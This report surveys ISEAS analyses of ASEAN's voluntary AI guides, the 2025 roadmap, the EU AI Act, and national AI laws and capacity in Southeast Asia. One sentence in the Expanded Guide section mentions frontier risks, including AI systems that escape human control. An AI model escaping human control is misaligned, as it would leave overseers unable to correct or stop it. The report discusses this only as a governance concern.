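# ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute analyses of ASEAN's AI governance frameworks

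## The institute and the ASEAN guides it analyses

The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute is a research institute in Singapore that studies the politics, economies and societies of Southeast Asia. Since 2023 it has published a small body of work on how the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a group of eleven states, tries to govern artificial intelligence (AI). ASEAN has no AI law of its own, but it has voluntary guidance: a general guide from February 2024, a supplement on generative AI from January 2025, and a roadmap from the same year. The institute's work examines how far this guidance can replace binding rules, whether firms and governments have the means to follow it, and whether ASEAN can coordinate its members well enough to make it effective.

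### The institute and its authors

ISEAS is an autonomous organisation founded in 1968. Its ASEAN Studies Centre produces most of its sustained work on AI governance, which appears in three places. *ISEAS Perspective* publishes short papers on current events by the institute's researchers. *Trends in Southeast Asia* publishes longer studies for policymakers and scholars. Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, publishes articles by outsiders and adapted versions of the institute's papers. A notice in the Trends series states that the author is "wholly responsible" for the views in it. Perspective papers and Fulcrum articles also appear under their authors' names, so it is safest to attribute the views in them to the authors, not the institute.

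Kristina Fong, an economist at the ASEAN Studies Centre, wrote three of the five main texts. In *ASEAN's New Dilemma*, published in August 2023, half a year before ASEAN's general guide, Fong (2023) predicted that any region-wide AI policy would consist of best practices without legal force. The prediction was correct, but fairly easy to make because ASEAN had agreed that February to write a "guide". In Fulcrum's *Beyond the Guide* (2024), Ngo Di Lan, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, welcomed the finished guide as a first step and urged ASEAN's members to start talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk uses of AI, especially military ones. In *From Paper to Practice*, a Trends study from June 2024, Fong (2024) judged the guide's light approach right for the region but warned that the costs of following it would burden small firms most.

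Fong's third text, Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?* (February 2026), is an adapted Perspective paper on national policies. Fong finds that governments combine soft law, meaning guidelines that no court can enforce, with a base of hard law, meaning enforceable statutes on matters such as data protection and cybersecurity. In the most recent of the five texts, *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (2026), Aditya Vikram Kashyap argues that banks, hospitals and ministries should test the AI systems they use, and take responsibility for them, even where governments delay their AI laws. Kashyap writes about national law and supervision, so the article is only indirectly relevant to ASEAN's guidance. Three of the five texts are by one economist, Fong, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among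 independent authors would be.

### ASEAN and the audience of the Guide

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997, Cambodia in 1999 and Timor-Leste in October 2025. The members decide by consensus, consulting until no government objects. A voluntary guide on AI is typical of this process. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the process usually produces roadmaps, declarations, working groups and consultations, which suit states that have little in common politically or economically.

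The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide) followed from ASEAN's digital masterplan for 2025, which called for regional best-practice guidance. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024. It is mainly for organisations, which it divides into developers, who design or build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. It assigns most of the tasks to deployers. Two shorter sections at the end give recommendations for governments. The Guide draws on ethics guidelines from UNESCO and the European Union, and the risk-assessment form in its annex is adapted from one that Singapore's data protection authority published in 2020.

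The Guide covers only "traditional" AI, the kind that predicts, filters or recommends, and leaves generative AI for later, although one of its case studies concerns Singapore's rules for government products that run on large language models. It covers commercial uses and excludes military ones, but its wording, "non-military or dual-use applications", leaves unclear whether it covers technology with both civil and military uses. This gap is awkward given Ngo's concern with autonomous weapons. Adoption is voluntary, and the Guide does not change anyone's duties under national law.

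### Seven principles and four parts

The guide begins with seven principles. Transparency and explainability means telling people when an AI system is in use and explaining its output in terms they can follow. If a model is too opaque for that, a deployer may instead use audit trails or evidence that the same input yields the same result. Fairness and equity means that deployers test regularly for bias against particular groups. Security and safety covers both attacks on a system, such as tampering with its training data, and harm the system causes. Human-centricity rules out design tricks that steer users against their own interests, and also covers the effect of AI on jobs. Privacy and data governance means using personal data in line with national data protection laws. Accountability and integrity means that deployers are responsible for their systems' decisions. Robustness and reliability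 means a system should cope with errors and unexpected input.

A four-part framework turns the principles into tasks. The part on internal governance covers who in an organisation is responsible for AI. ASEAN suggests a multidisciplinary ethics board, but acknowledges that this may be too onerous for a small company. Singapore's government provides an example of a lighter arrangement. Its teams may experiment internally without permission, but need approval from a central group before outsiders test a product and again before full release. Another part explains how to choose the level of human involvement in a decision. The part on operations management covers defining the problem, collecting data, modelling, analysing the results, deployment and monitoring, with a risk assessment before data collection. In the part on communication, ASEAN asks deployers to disclose their use of AI, open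 channels for complaints, and let a human review automated decisions that significantly affect someone.

### Choosing the level of human involvement

A deployer starts from the purpose of the system, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions, and checks it against the seven principles and the organisation's own values. The deployer then asks how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach and how likely it is. The answers place the system on a grid of the probability of harm against its severity. ASEAN sets no scale for either axis, reasoning that harm differs from sector to sector. It suggests considering the effects on lives and livelihoods, the integrity of markets and privacy, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone.

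The place on the grid gives a level of risk, which points to one of three arrangements:

- Human-in-the-loop: the system only makes recommendations, and a person decides.
- Human-over-the-loop: the system acts while a person supervises and can step in, like the driver of a car that steers itself.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system decides alone, with no option of a human override.

A system with low severity and low probability of harm poses minimal risk and may run largely by itself. One that is high on both should have a human in the loop. The Guide defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability of harm, which covers three of the four combinations. Minimal risk covers the fourth, which leaves none for the medium level that the Guide also names, so a deployer whose system is high on only one measure has to rely on judgement.

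ASEAN illustrates explainability with software that estimates patients' risk of cardiac arrest. For a hospital that wants to use such software, the severity of harm is high because a missed case can kill. Even if tests on the hospital's own patients turn up few errors, so that the probability of harm is low, the severity alone makes this a high-risk system. The hospital should therefore keep a human in the loop, so that the software supplies an estimate and a doctor makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment. To judge the estimate, the doctor needs to know which factors, such as age or blood pressure, drove it. ASEAN also warns of automation bias, the habit of approving whatever the system proposes because it is usually right. The fewer errors the doctor sees, the easier it becomes to miss the next one. The hospital then records its assessment, using the form in the annex if it wishes,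 and repeats it as the system changes.

An online shop that recommends products is at the other extreme. A poor suggestion does the customer little harm, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop provided it tells customers that their purchase history shapes what they see. A system that Singapore's education ministry was developing falls between the hospital and the shop. It recommends exercises to pupils, while teachers follow progress on a dashboard, intervene where necessary and add their own recommendations. ASEAN does not label the system, but human-over-the-loop fits best.

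Deployers may also consider whether human involvement is practical. ASEAN's example is high-speed financial trading, where nobody could approve each transaction in time. Yet trading errors can do severe damage, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop, and the Guide has no rule for whether severity or feasibility should prevail. The deployer decides, and no outside body has to check the decision.

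The Guide recommends that national governments train workers, support start-ups, fund research, promote tools that help businesses test their systems, and inform the public. At the regional level, it proposes compiling case studies, setting up a Working Group on AI Governance, and adapting the Guide to generative AI. ASEAN set up the working group in March 2024, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*.

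### The Expanded Guide

ASEAN released that adaptation, the Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI (the Expanded Guide), at a meeting of digital ministers in Thailand on 17 January 2025, according to Chambers' *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics Covering Generative AI Released*. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a prompt. The Expanded Guide keeps the seven principles and six risks from the first document. The risks are plausible mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, infringement of intellectual property, leaks of private or confidential data, and bias learned from training data. It adds a short passage on "frontier" risks, including help with building biological weapons and systems that escape human control. ASEAN reported there a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not yet escape control.

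ASEAN wrote the Expanded Guide for a different audience, policymakers at the regional level, and left out recommendations to national governments. The guide's proposals cover nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What ASEAN could do |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Agree how developers, cloud providers, deployers and users share responsibility, on the model of cloud computing contracts |
| Data | Pool good datasets in regional languages; bring rules on personal data closer together |
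| Trusted development and deployment | Write safety guidelines; agree what developers should disclose to those who use their models |
| Incident reporting | Settle on common definitions of an AI incident and common ways to track one |
| Testing and assurance | Develop benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures; agree on a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Encourage rewards for finding vulnerabilities; share knowledge of attacks; write guidelines on secure design |
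| Content provenance | Share experience with watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and national AI safety institutes together to share findings and set priorities |
| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use, especially in public services; run training and awareness campaigns |

All of these appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", and none has a deadline. Where international standards exist, ASEAN mostly proposes to follow them, citing the standards body ISO, the US agency NIST and the OECD. The more distinctive proposals concern language and culture. Leading models are trained mainly on English text, and two of the four case studies describe attempts to compensate for this. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained PhoGPT, a small open-source model, on 102 billion words of Vietnamese, while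 Thailand's government is spending about US$3 million on ThaiLLM, an open model for Thai.

The proposals are addressed to ASEAN, not to firms, so they depend on the association's ability to organise joint work. ASEAN has since created a body to do this for safety, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* dates the declaration that created it to 26 October 2025.

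### The Responsible AI Roadmap

ASEAN adopted its Responsible AI Roadmap (2025–2030) on 5 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Responsible AI Roadmap 2025-2030 was adopted*. The member states developed the two guides together, but the American contractor DAI produced the roadmap with funding from the US Agency for International Development, building on research by the consultancy Access Partnership. A disclaimer makes DAI responsible for the contents. The roadmap is therefore weaker evidence than the guides of what the governments want.

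The Roadmap of ASEAN (2025) has two sets of actions. The first is for ASEAN's own bodies and covers skills, inclusion, governance and cooperation. It includes a continuing task to keep the Roadmap in line with the Guide and with the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, ASEAN's planned agreement on digital trade. The second is for individual countries, grouped into three levels of readiness. "Emerging" countries should write a national AI strategy and name a body to carry it out. "Promising" countries should give that body the power to coordinate the rest of government, and should set up a sandbox, a controlled setting in which firms can try out AI under a regulator's supervision. "Advanced" countries should revise their existing frameworks and build expertise in techniques that protect privacy while data is in use.

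After workshops across the region, the drafters picked out eight priorities from the regional set:

1. AI skills in the public sector
2. support for start-ups
3. digital infrastructure
4. public participation
5. secure platforms for sharing data
6. dialogue on governance among governments, companies and civil society
7. cross-border projects
8. a voice in global forums

Most of these would build capacity or bring people together, and none would place an obligation on a company that develops or sells AI.

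## Voluntary guidance compared with binding law

The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* noted that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide in February 2024, on the same day that European Union (EU) governments approved the technical details of the EU AI Act. The Guide is soft law, while the Act is hard law, which regulators and courts can enforce. Both take a risk-based approach, with stricter expectations for AI systems that could do more harm, but they differ on who decides which systems are risky and what happens to a firm that ignores that decision.

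### The Guide and the EU AI Act

The European Commission describes four levels of risk in the EU's AI Act. The Act bans nine practices that pose an "unacceptable" risk, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams, are legal but subject to strict duties. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties. Most other AI, such as spam filters, is subject to no new duties.

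| | The Guide | The EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Nobody; organisations choose whether to adopt it | Public and private bodies that sell or use AI in the EU, including those based elsewhere |
| Banned uses | None | Nine practices |
| Who decides the level of risk | The organisation that deploys the system | The law, through lists of products and uses |
| Who enforces | Nobody | National authorities for most systems; the EU's AI Office for general-purpose models |
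| Maximum fine | None | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for banned practices; €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |

The maximum fine for a large company is the higher of the two figures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets out for banned practices. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower figure.

Under the Guide, a bank that buys software to score loan applicants assesses the risk itself and chooses the level of human involvement. If it does neither, it breaks no rule unless some national law applies. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank has no say in the classification. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the resulting obligations. Before selling the software, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality,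 accuracy and human oversight. The supplier must also register the system in a public database. The bank must assign a competent person to oversee the software, assess its effect on fundamental rights, and tell applicants that it is in use. Applicants can demand an explanation of the decision.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its first eight bans took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Those for sensitive uses such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment's preamble attributes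 the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The delay is relevant to ASEAN because the EU could not prepare for its own high-risk rules on time, even with a parliament, a common court and a large civil service. It also shows how much binding law can depend on voluntary standards. The Act sets the results that a high-risk system must achieve but leaves many of the methods to such standards. Regulators presume that a supplier who follows the official standards complies with the law. Without them, suppliers faced upcoming binding duties with no settled way to show compliance.

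### Fong's case for voluntary guidance

Fong judged that a more ambitious scheme than the Guide "would miss the mark" in Southeast Asia because ASEAN has no central legislature, its members differ widely in digital and regulatory capacity, and ASEAN had chosen to put business innovation first.

Fong's survey of the ten countries that were ASEAN members in 2024 illustrates the difference in capacity. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific policies on AI governance. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam had only mentioned the subject in broader plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither. Fong applies similar reasoning to firms. She argues that officials who write detailed rules from above know little about daily operations and may overlook how much less a small firm can manage than a large one, so they could set safeguards at the wrong level. She prefers to build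 rules from the bottom up, starting from what organisations learn in practice.

This is a good argument against identical duties for everyone, but binding rules can set different duties for different parties. The EU simplifies paperwork and lowers the maximum fines for small firms. ASEAN's free-trade area gave Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam more time to cut tariffs than it gave the older members. An AI agreement could also give them more time.

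Fong was right that ASEAN wanted to protect innovation. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the Guide "business-friendly". But this does not show that binding rules would harm innovation, and Fong gives no estimate of the damage. The European Commission argues instead that common rules increase trust in AI, and so demand for it, and give suppliers access to a bigger market. It has no figures for this either, so neither side has tested its forecast.

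Fong also credits the Guide with three merits:

- It lays groundwork. Countries with and without AI policies can use it as a common starting point, which matters because AI services cross borders. It also supports interoperability, meaning enough agreement between national rules for a firm that meets one country's rules to operate in another at little extra cost.
- It keeps people in control. Fong compares its provisions for human takeover to a circuit breaker, with self-driving vehicles as an example, and considers human involvement a condition for holding anyone accountable.
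- It treats AI as an "ecosystem". Fong compares the seven principles with an index by the technology company Cisco, which rates a business on strategy, infrastructure, data, governance, talent and culture. She approves of the Guide for addressing the culture of the whole organisation as well as the technology.

Of the three merits, only laying groundwork depends much on the Guide being voluntary, because countries at very different stages could all accept it at once. The other two concern the Guide's content, and a binding law could include the same provisions. The EU AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

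Fong acknowledges that the flexibility she values could also make the Guide ineffective. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that neither ASEAN guide has an enforcement mechanism and links this to ASEAN's policy of not interfering in members' affairs. The US-ASEAN Business Council expected the Guide's effect to depend on how closely governments used it in their own strategies. At least one government has used it, according to Fong's 2026 article in Fulcrum, which reports that Brunei cited the Guide as a key source for its 2025 national AI guide. Brunei's document is also voluntary, so this is evidence that the Guide has influenced a government, but not yet that it has influenced the conduct of firms.

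Fong supports binding law in some areas. Most of the Guide is meant to prevent harm before a system is in use (*ex ante*). She wants more *ex-post* rules, which give victims redress afterwards, and suggests adding provisions on AI-generated content to copyright law because this would be faster than drafting a new statute. She also says governments should legislate quickly on crimes committed with AI. Her case for voluntary guidance is therefore mainly about how organisations manage their own systems.

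### Whether ASEAN could agree on binding rules

In 2023, before the Guide was published, Fong argued that ASEAN's approach would differ from the EU's mainly because ASEAN has no legislature, and inferred that no regional policy would be legally binding. Fong is right about the legislature. The European Parliament and the EU's governments can pass a regulation that applies directly to companies in every member state, including states that voted against it, but no ASEAN body has that power.

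States without a common parliament can still sign binding treaties. In December 1995, ten Southeast Asian governments signed a treaty in Bangkok that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It took effect in 1997 and forbids its parties to develop, acquire or possess nuclear weapons. In 2002, the ten ASEAN members of the time signed an agreement on smoke haze that drifts across borders from forest and peat fires. It too is legally binding, and it took effect the following year after six ratifications.

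The haze agreement also shows the limits of a treaty. Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014. It has no court or fines, and leaves disputes to consultation and negotiation. A treaty on AI would likewise bind governments first, and each would have to pass and enforce its own law before any company had a new duty. ASEAN's lack of a legislature therefore rules out its own version of the EU AI Act, but not a binding agreement with weaker enforcement.

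Ngo Di Lan proposed such an agreement in Fulcrum, in the form of a treaty or code of conduct. His main concern is weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, which could start or escalate a conflict that no government intended. The agreement would also cover civilian matters, including data governance, biased algorithms and the use of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) in critical decisions. The EU AI Act cannot serve as a model for the military part because it exempts systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

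Ngo concedes that governments would find binding measures far harder to agree on than guidance. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any of its eleven members can veto the text. The nuclear treaty was easier to agree on because no state in the region had nuclear weapons to give up. Autonomous weapons are harder because armed forces may want them, and governments would first have to settle what "meaningful" control is. Compliance would also be difficult to check, since a software change can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that chooses its own targets.

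A treaty is possible under consensus, but a narrow one is easier to agree on. A ban on weapons that attack people without human approval would have a better chance than an agreement that also had to settle data governance and algorithmic bias. A non-binding code of conduct would be easier still, though it would add to the soft law that Ngo considers insufficient.

Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, proposes a different route, through national laws. Trajano, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, says ASEAN's lack of a parliament makes binding regional law "more challenging", a weaker claim than Fong's. Trajano thinks soft law suits countries that are still building expertise and institutions, but that they should move to enforceable rules once they have a basic level of both. Trajano recommends that Singapore go first because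 it has the technical ability and already has a Cybersecurity Act in effect, and because its neighbours could align their laws with its own. Trajano also argues that gaps in the law help bad actors, make AI disputes harder to resolve and deter investors.

The claim about investors is as untested as Fong's about innovation. Trajano also acknowledges that Singapore's present approach leaves it free to make AI agreements with other countries with few restrictions. No ASEAN member had a dedicated AI law when Trajano wrote in September 2025. Vietnam passed one three months later, while Singapore still had none, so events did not follow the proposed order.

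### Risk tiers and national laws

Fong rejects the EU's legal form for ASEAN but recommends its method of sorting systems by risk. She argues that following the whole Guide at once would be expensive for a firm, so it should start with its riskiest systems. Firms could sort systems by the harm they could cause, such as damage to reputations from deepfakes, by the amount of sensitive data they collect, or by industry, with finance and healthcare first. These tiers would mainly determine which systems firms deal with first, rather than which legal duties apply, as in the EU. Fong adds that governments could later use the same tiers to decide where binding rules would do most good.

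By 2026 several governments were making such decisions. That year, Fong found a national pattern with two levels, soft law on a base of hard law. Han-Wei Liu, a legal scholar at Singapore Management University, describes a different pair of levels. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on AI Governance in ASEAN* (2026), Liu sees ASEAN's guides as a voluntary regional floor on which each country builds its own system.

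The two accounts are compatible, but Liu's leaves more room for differences between countries. Singapore fits both because it has no general AI statute and relies on voluntary frameworks together with existing laws, an approach Liu calls the "adjacent-law model". Vietnam fits Liu's account but is an exception to Fong's pattern, because its AI rules are binding. Liu also gives a reason to doubt Trajano's advice to Singapore, which is that a country with capable regulators and well-developed laws may control AI risks credibly without a dedicated act. On this view, having such an act is a poor measure of how well a country governs AI.

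Liu compares Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore and finds that none reproduces the EU's framework. They agree on principles but differ on scope, risk classes, institutions and liability. This is evidence against a strong form of the "Brussels effect", the idea that EU rules spread because other countries copy them into their own law. Liu calls their approach selective adaptation. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia use their AI legislation to promote domestic industry and skills as well as to control risk.

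Vietnam's law took effect on 1 March 2026, and Fong reports that the government will phase it in over four years. Like the EU, Vietnam classifies systems by risk, but it has fewer classes, partly because the EU has a separate top class for banned practices while Vietnam's classes cover only lawful systems. According to Fong, the EU classifies a system by its purpose and Vietnam by its potential impact. Credit scoring, for example, is high-risk in the EU because it is on a list. An impact test depends more on judgement about consequences, which makes it more like the Guide's grid of severity and probability. It could adapt better to new uses, but suppliers may find it harder to know in advance how their systems will be classified.

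Kashyap writes that systems already in use have 12 months to comply with Vietnam's law, until March 2027, and those in healthcare, education and finance have 18 months, until September 2027. Two days before the law took effect, an American trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked the Vietnamese government for an 18-month moratorium. Foreign suppliers of high-risk systems must keep a contact point in Vietnam. If a system needs certification before use, its supplier must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

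Vietnam's example weakens the argument that ASEAN's less prepared members must wait for binding rules. In 2024 Fong listed Vietnam among the countries that had only mentioned AI governance in wider plans, yet it legislated before Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. However, when Fong wrote in February 2026, the government had not settled the details of enforcement and planned to appoint the regulators during the year.

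Thai officials began drafting an AI law in 2023, modeled on the EU AI Act. Work then stalled for about two years, and the agency in charge later said the text had needed adapting to local conditions. The draft lets each sector's regulators decide which uses are high-risk, on the theory that they know their industries best and are less likely to burden harmless activities by mistake. The agency revised its principles after a public consultation in 2025, but the law was still a draft in September 2026, according to Legal Theory Blog. Indonesia has chosen a lighter framework that also works sector by sector. Fong expected the president to sign it in early 2026. Kashyap reports that two presidential regulations, one on an AI roadmap and one on AI ethics, still awaited signature in September.

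### What to document while the rules wait

Kashyap accepts that governments may have good reasons to give companies more time, but argues that a delay postpones only AI-specific duties. Banks and hospitals remain subject to their licences and to consumer and personal data laws. They can start collecting evidence about their AI systems now, and Kashyap divides this work between supplier and user.

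The supplier should state in writing what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models includes a template that buyers could use for their requests. The bank or hospital should then run and record its own tests, because suppliers usually test in Europe or the United States. Good results on English data do not show how well a model reads Thai medical notes or loan files in Indonesian. The contract should require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, report incidents by a fixed deadline and cooperate with inspectors. It should also let the buyer suspend use.

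Kashyap's example is the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the country's banks. In 2024 it reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices for the industry. It cannot fine a bank for departing from them, but it inspects banks, can consider how they handle AI when assessing their risk, and can scrutinize weak performers more closely. The good practices are soft law backed by a regulator, which the Guide lacks.

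The approach is harder to apply where regulators are weak or the user has no licence to lose. A small hospital also has little bargaining power over a large foreign supplier. If a supplier will not disclose enough, Kashyap advises the buyer to test more, limit what the system does, or not rely on it.

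## Whether firms and governments can carry out the guidance

Whether a deployer can follow the Guide depends partly on its own money and staff, and partly on its government. Fong's papers cover whether a country has the laws that AI safeguards build on, whether its courts and regulators can enforce them, and whether its firms can afford to comply.

### Laws in place

In 2023, Fong listed AI strategies for six of ASEAN's ten members at the time: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand (in draft) and Vietnam. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar had only general plans for the digital economy. Of those plans, only Cambodia's mentioned AI, mostly as an industry to develop.

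An AI strategy is weak evidence that a government can control AI's risks, because much of it concerns economic growth and skills. The Philippines and Vietnam both had strategies in 2023, yet neither had a specific policy on AI governance, according to Fong's 2024 survey.

Fong therefore also looked for four "building blocks": laws on data protection, cybersecurity, intellectual property and consumer protection. These laws can be useful without mentioning AI. If a lender's chatbot leaks customers' salaries, for example, a data protection law may give the customers a claim against the lender. All ten countries had a copyright law, but four lacked at least one of the other blocks. Fong also found that existing laws dealt poorly with fabricated content, and warned that laws against fake news fail if the public sees their enforcement as oppressive. Malaysia passed such a law in 2018 and repealed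 it a year later.

Fong's 2026 article in Fulcrum again discusses the four countries without strategies, and adds Timor-Leste. ASEAN's *Digital Outlook* (2026) lists national laws, using data from before October 2025. The table combines information from both publications.

| Country | Missing in 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | AI strategy; data protection order | Issued an AI governance guide and a data protection order in 2025 |
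| Cambodia | AI strategy; cybercrime law | Still preparing a strategy; data protection law in draft |
| Laos | AI strategy; consumer protection decree for online trade | Still preparing a strategy; relies on a 2017 law on electronic data |
| Myanmar | AI strategy; cybersecurity and data protection laws | Still preparing a strategy; cybersecurity law passed in 2025, but no data protection law |
| Timor-Leste | Not yet a member | Digital plan does not mention AI; no data protection law |

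Brunei made the most progress. Cambodia's apparent decline on data protection is probably due to a change in Fong's standard. In 2023 she counted a single article of its e-commerce law as data protection legislation, but in 2026 she named Cambodia among the countries that had yet to implement a data protection law. The sources disagree about Laos. Fong credits it with a data protection law, while ASEAN lists only a draft. ASEAN also lists a national AI strategy for Laos, but according to Fong and the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era*, the country has yet to adopt a final one. Such inventories are good for finding large gaps but less reliable for ranking countries at similar stages.

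Timor-Leste has the largest gap, with only 34% of its people using the internet in 2023, compared with 58.5% in Myanmar, the next lowest. Fong says it should improve its basic digital services before making plans for AI. However, people can use foreign AI services before their government has a plan. In May 2023, Indonesia accounted for 4.7% of the world's visits to ChatGPT, the fourth-largest share, although it had fewer than five fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Its large population explains part of this, but Fong is still right that a service can spread quickly in a country with modest infrastructure.

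### Courts and regulators

Fong compared institutions using two World Bank indicators from 2021, rule of law and regulatory quality. Both are percentile ranks, so a rank of 89 means a country scores higher than 89% of the countries compared. ASEAN's high-income members averaged 89.0 for rule of law and 90.9 for regulatory quality. Its upper-middle-income members averaged 57.5 and 63.9. Vietnam ranked at 48.6 and 38.0, Cambodia and Laos between 18 and 28 on both indicators, and Myanmar at 5.8 and 11.5.

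These differences limit Fong's proposal for more ex-post rules. Suppose a fraudster clones a shopkeeper's voice and persuades her customers to send money. To get redress, the shopkeeper needs a law that covers the act, police who can trace the fraudster, and a court that can order compensation and enforce payment. Parliament can amend an existing statute to cover the act, but the police and courts take longer to improve. Fong concludes that ex-post rules may be workable for now only in the more developed economies, and that the others should start by strengthening their core laws.

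The conclusion is plausible for Myanmar, but less so for Vietnam, which Fong places in the same group because both joined ASEAN late. On rule of law, Vietnam was nine points below the upper-middle-income average, while Myanmar was 52 points below. When Vietnam passed its AI law in December 2025, it also updated its intellectual property and cybersecurity laws to deal with AI-related incidents. Fong had recommended something similar a year and a half earlier for countries with stronger institutions.

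Weak institutions make preventive rules hard to enforce too. A state that struggles to investigate a fraud will also struggle to inspect a hospital's AI system before doctors use it. The World Bank's figures are therefore a reason to expect that some countries would enforce any binding AI rule poorly, but they do not show that prevention would work better there than redress.

### Data-protection authorities as AI supervisors

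Governments that want to supervise AI could create a new agency or give the work to an existing one. In Fulcrum, Fong considers giving it to data-protection authorities, the agencies that enforce privacy law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, has encouraged governments to let these authorities police AI systems under the EU AI Act. Privacy officials from the G7 countries support the idea and argue that data-protection authorities have already written guidance on AI, assessed its effects on people and acted against companies that misused data.

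Asian privacy regulators have some of the same experience. South Korea's regulator published guidelines on generative AI in August 2025. Singapore's regulator helped write the country's Model AI Governance Framework and develop AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their systems. These examples show that privacy regulators can write useful guidance and build tools, but not that they can enforce AI rules.

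Enforcement would require new skills. A privacy regulator might establish that a bank obtained its customers' data lawfully, but the bank's credit model could still reject good applicants because its developer tested it badly. Fong says the authorities would have to learn to monitor the whole chain from developer to user, as well as the input data. They would also have to coordinate with competition and consumer protection agencies.

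Fong thinks Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are best placed to use this model, because they have more established AI industries and ways for their regulators to work together. Other countries would first have to spend money on staff and equipment. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste would also need a data protection law for the authority to enforce.

The Philippines may be a stronger candidate than Fong's list suggests. ASEAN's *Digital Outlook* records that the Philippine privacy commission issued guidelines in December 2024 on how the country's data privacy act applies to AI systems that process personal data. Governments could also supervise AI by sector. The Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act* reports that Indonesia's financial regulator has issued guidelines on AI governance for banks. But a financial regulator cannot oversee AI in schools or hospitals.

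### Costs and skills in firms

Many of the Guide's tasks require technical, risk management and compliance staff. Fong argues that the cost would burden micro, small and medium-sized enterprises (MSMEs) most. She cites a study by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, which found that large organisations spend more in total on complying with data protection rules, but that the smallest spend more per employee. For example, a testing tool priced at US$20,000 a year would cost a company with 1,000 employees US$20 per employee, and a company with 20 employees US$1,000 per employee. Small firms may also have to hire consultants for work that large firms can give to their own specialists.

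The Ponemon study is only indirect evidence, because it concerned data protection. A small firm can avoid the cost of following the Guide by ignoring it, but it would then be at a competitive disadvantage. Larger firms could adopt AI with safeguards, win the trust of customers and foreign partners, and increase their lead, which is the outcome Fong fears.

Going without safeguards can also be expensive. In a survey by the accounting firm PwC that Fong cites, 16% of firms worldwide said their worst recent data breach had cost between US$500,000 and US$999,000, and another 16% said between US$1 million and US$9 million. But Fong does not estimate the cost of following the Guide or how much it would reduce the risk of a breach, so a small firm cannot tell from these figures whether the safeguards are worth the cost.

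Money may not be enough, because the specialists are scarce. In a 2024 survey by ISACA, an association of information technology professionals, 41% of vacancies for privacy staff took more than three months to fill. ISC2, an association of cybersecurity professionals, estimated in 2023 that the world was short four million cybersecurity workers, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific region. Yet 47% of respondents to ISC2's survey had seen layoffs, budget cuts or hiring freezes in the previous year. Part of the problem may be that employers are unwilling to pay for people they need. Fong hopes government support for the profession will make employers value it more.

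These surveys do not compare Southeast Asian countries, but the consultancy BCG estimated in April 2025 that Singapore had about 3.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, Malaysia 0.5, and Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam about 0.2 each. The Straits Times reported the figures in *Asean is already economically divided. AI will make it worse*. A firm that has to test a model for bias needs people who understand models, though most AI professionals do not work in compliance.

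Besides suggesting that firms start with their riskiest systems, Fong proposes several kinds of help:

- Governments could offer MSMEs temporary tax breaks, or matching grants that add public money to what a firm spends on training. Firms with trained staff would later save on consultants.
- They could subsidise courses in red teaming, in which staff attack their own system to find its weaknesses. One method is a double tax deduction, which lets a firm subtract twice the cost of a course from its taxable income.
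- ASEAN could write more templates. It already has model contract clauses for sending personal data across borders, which spare a small firm from drafting its own.
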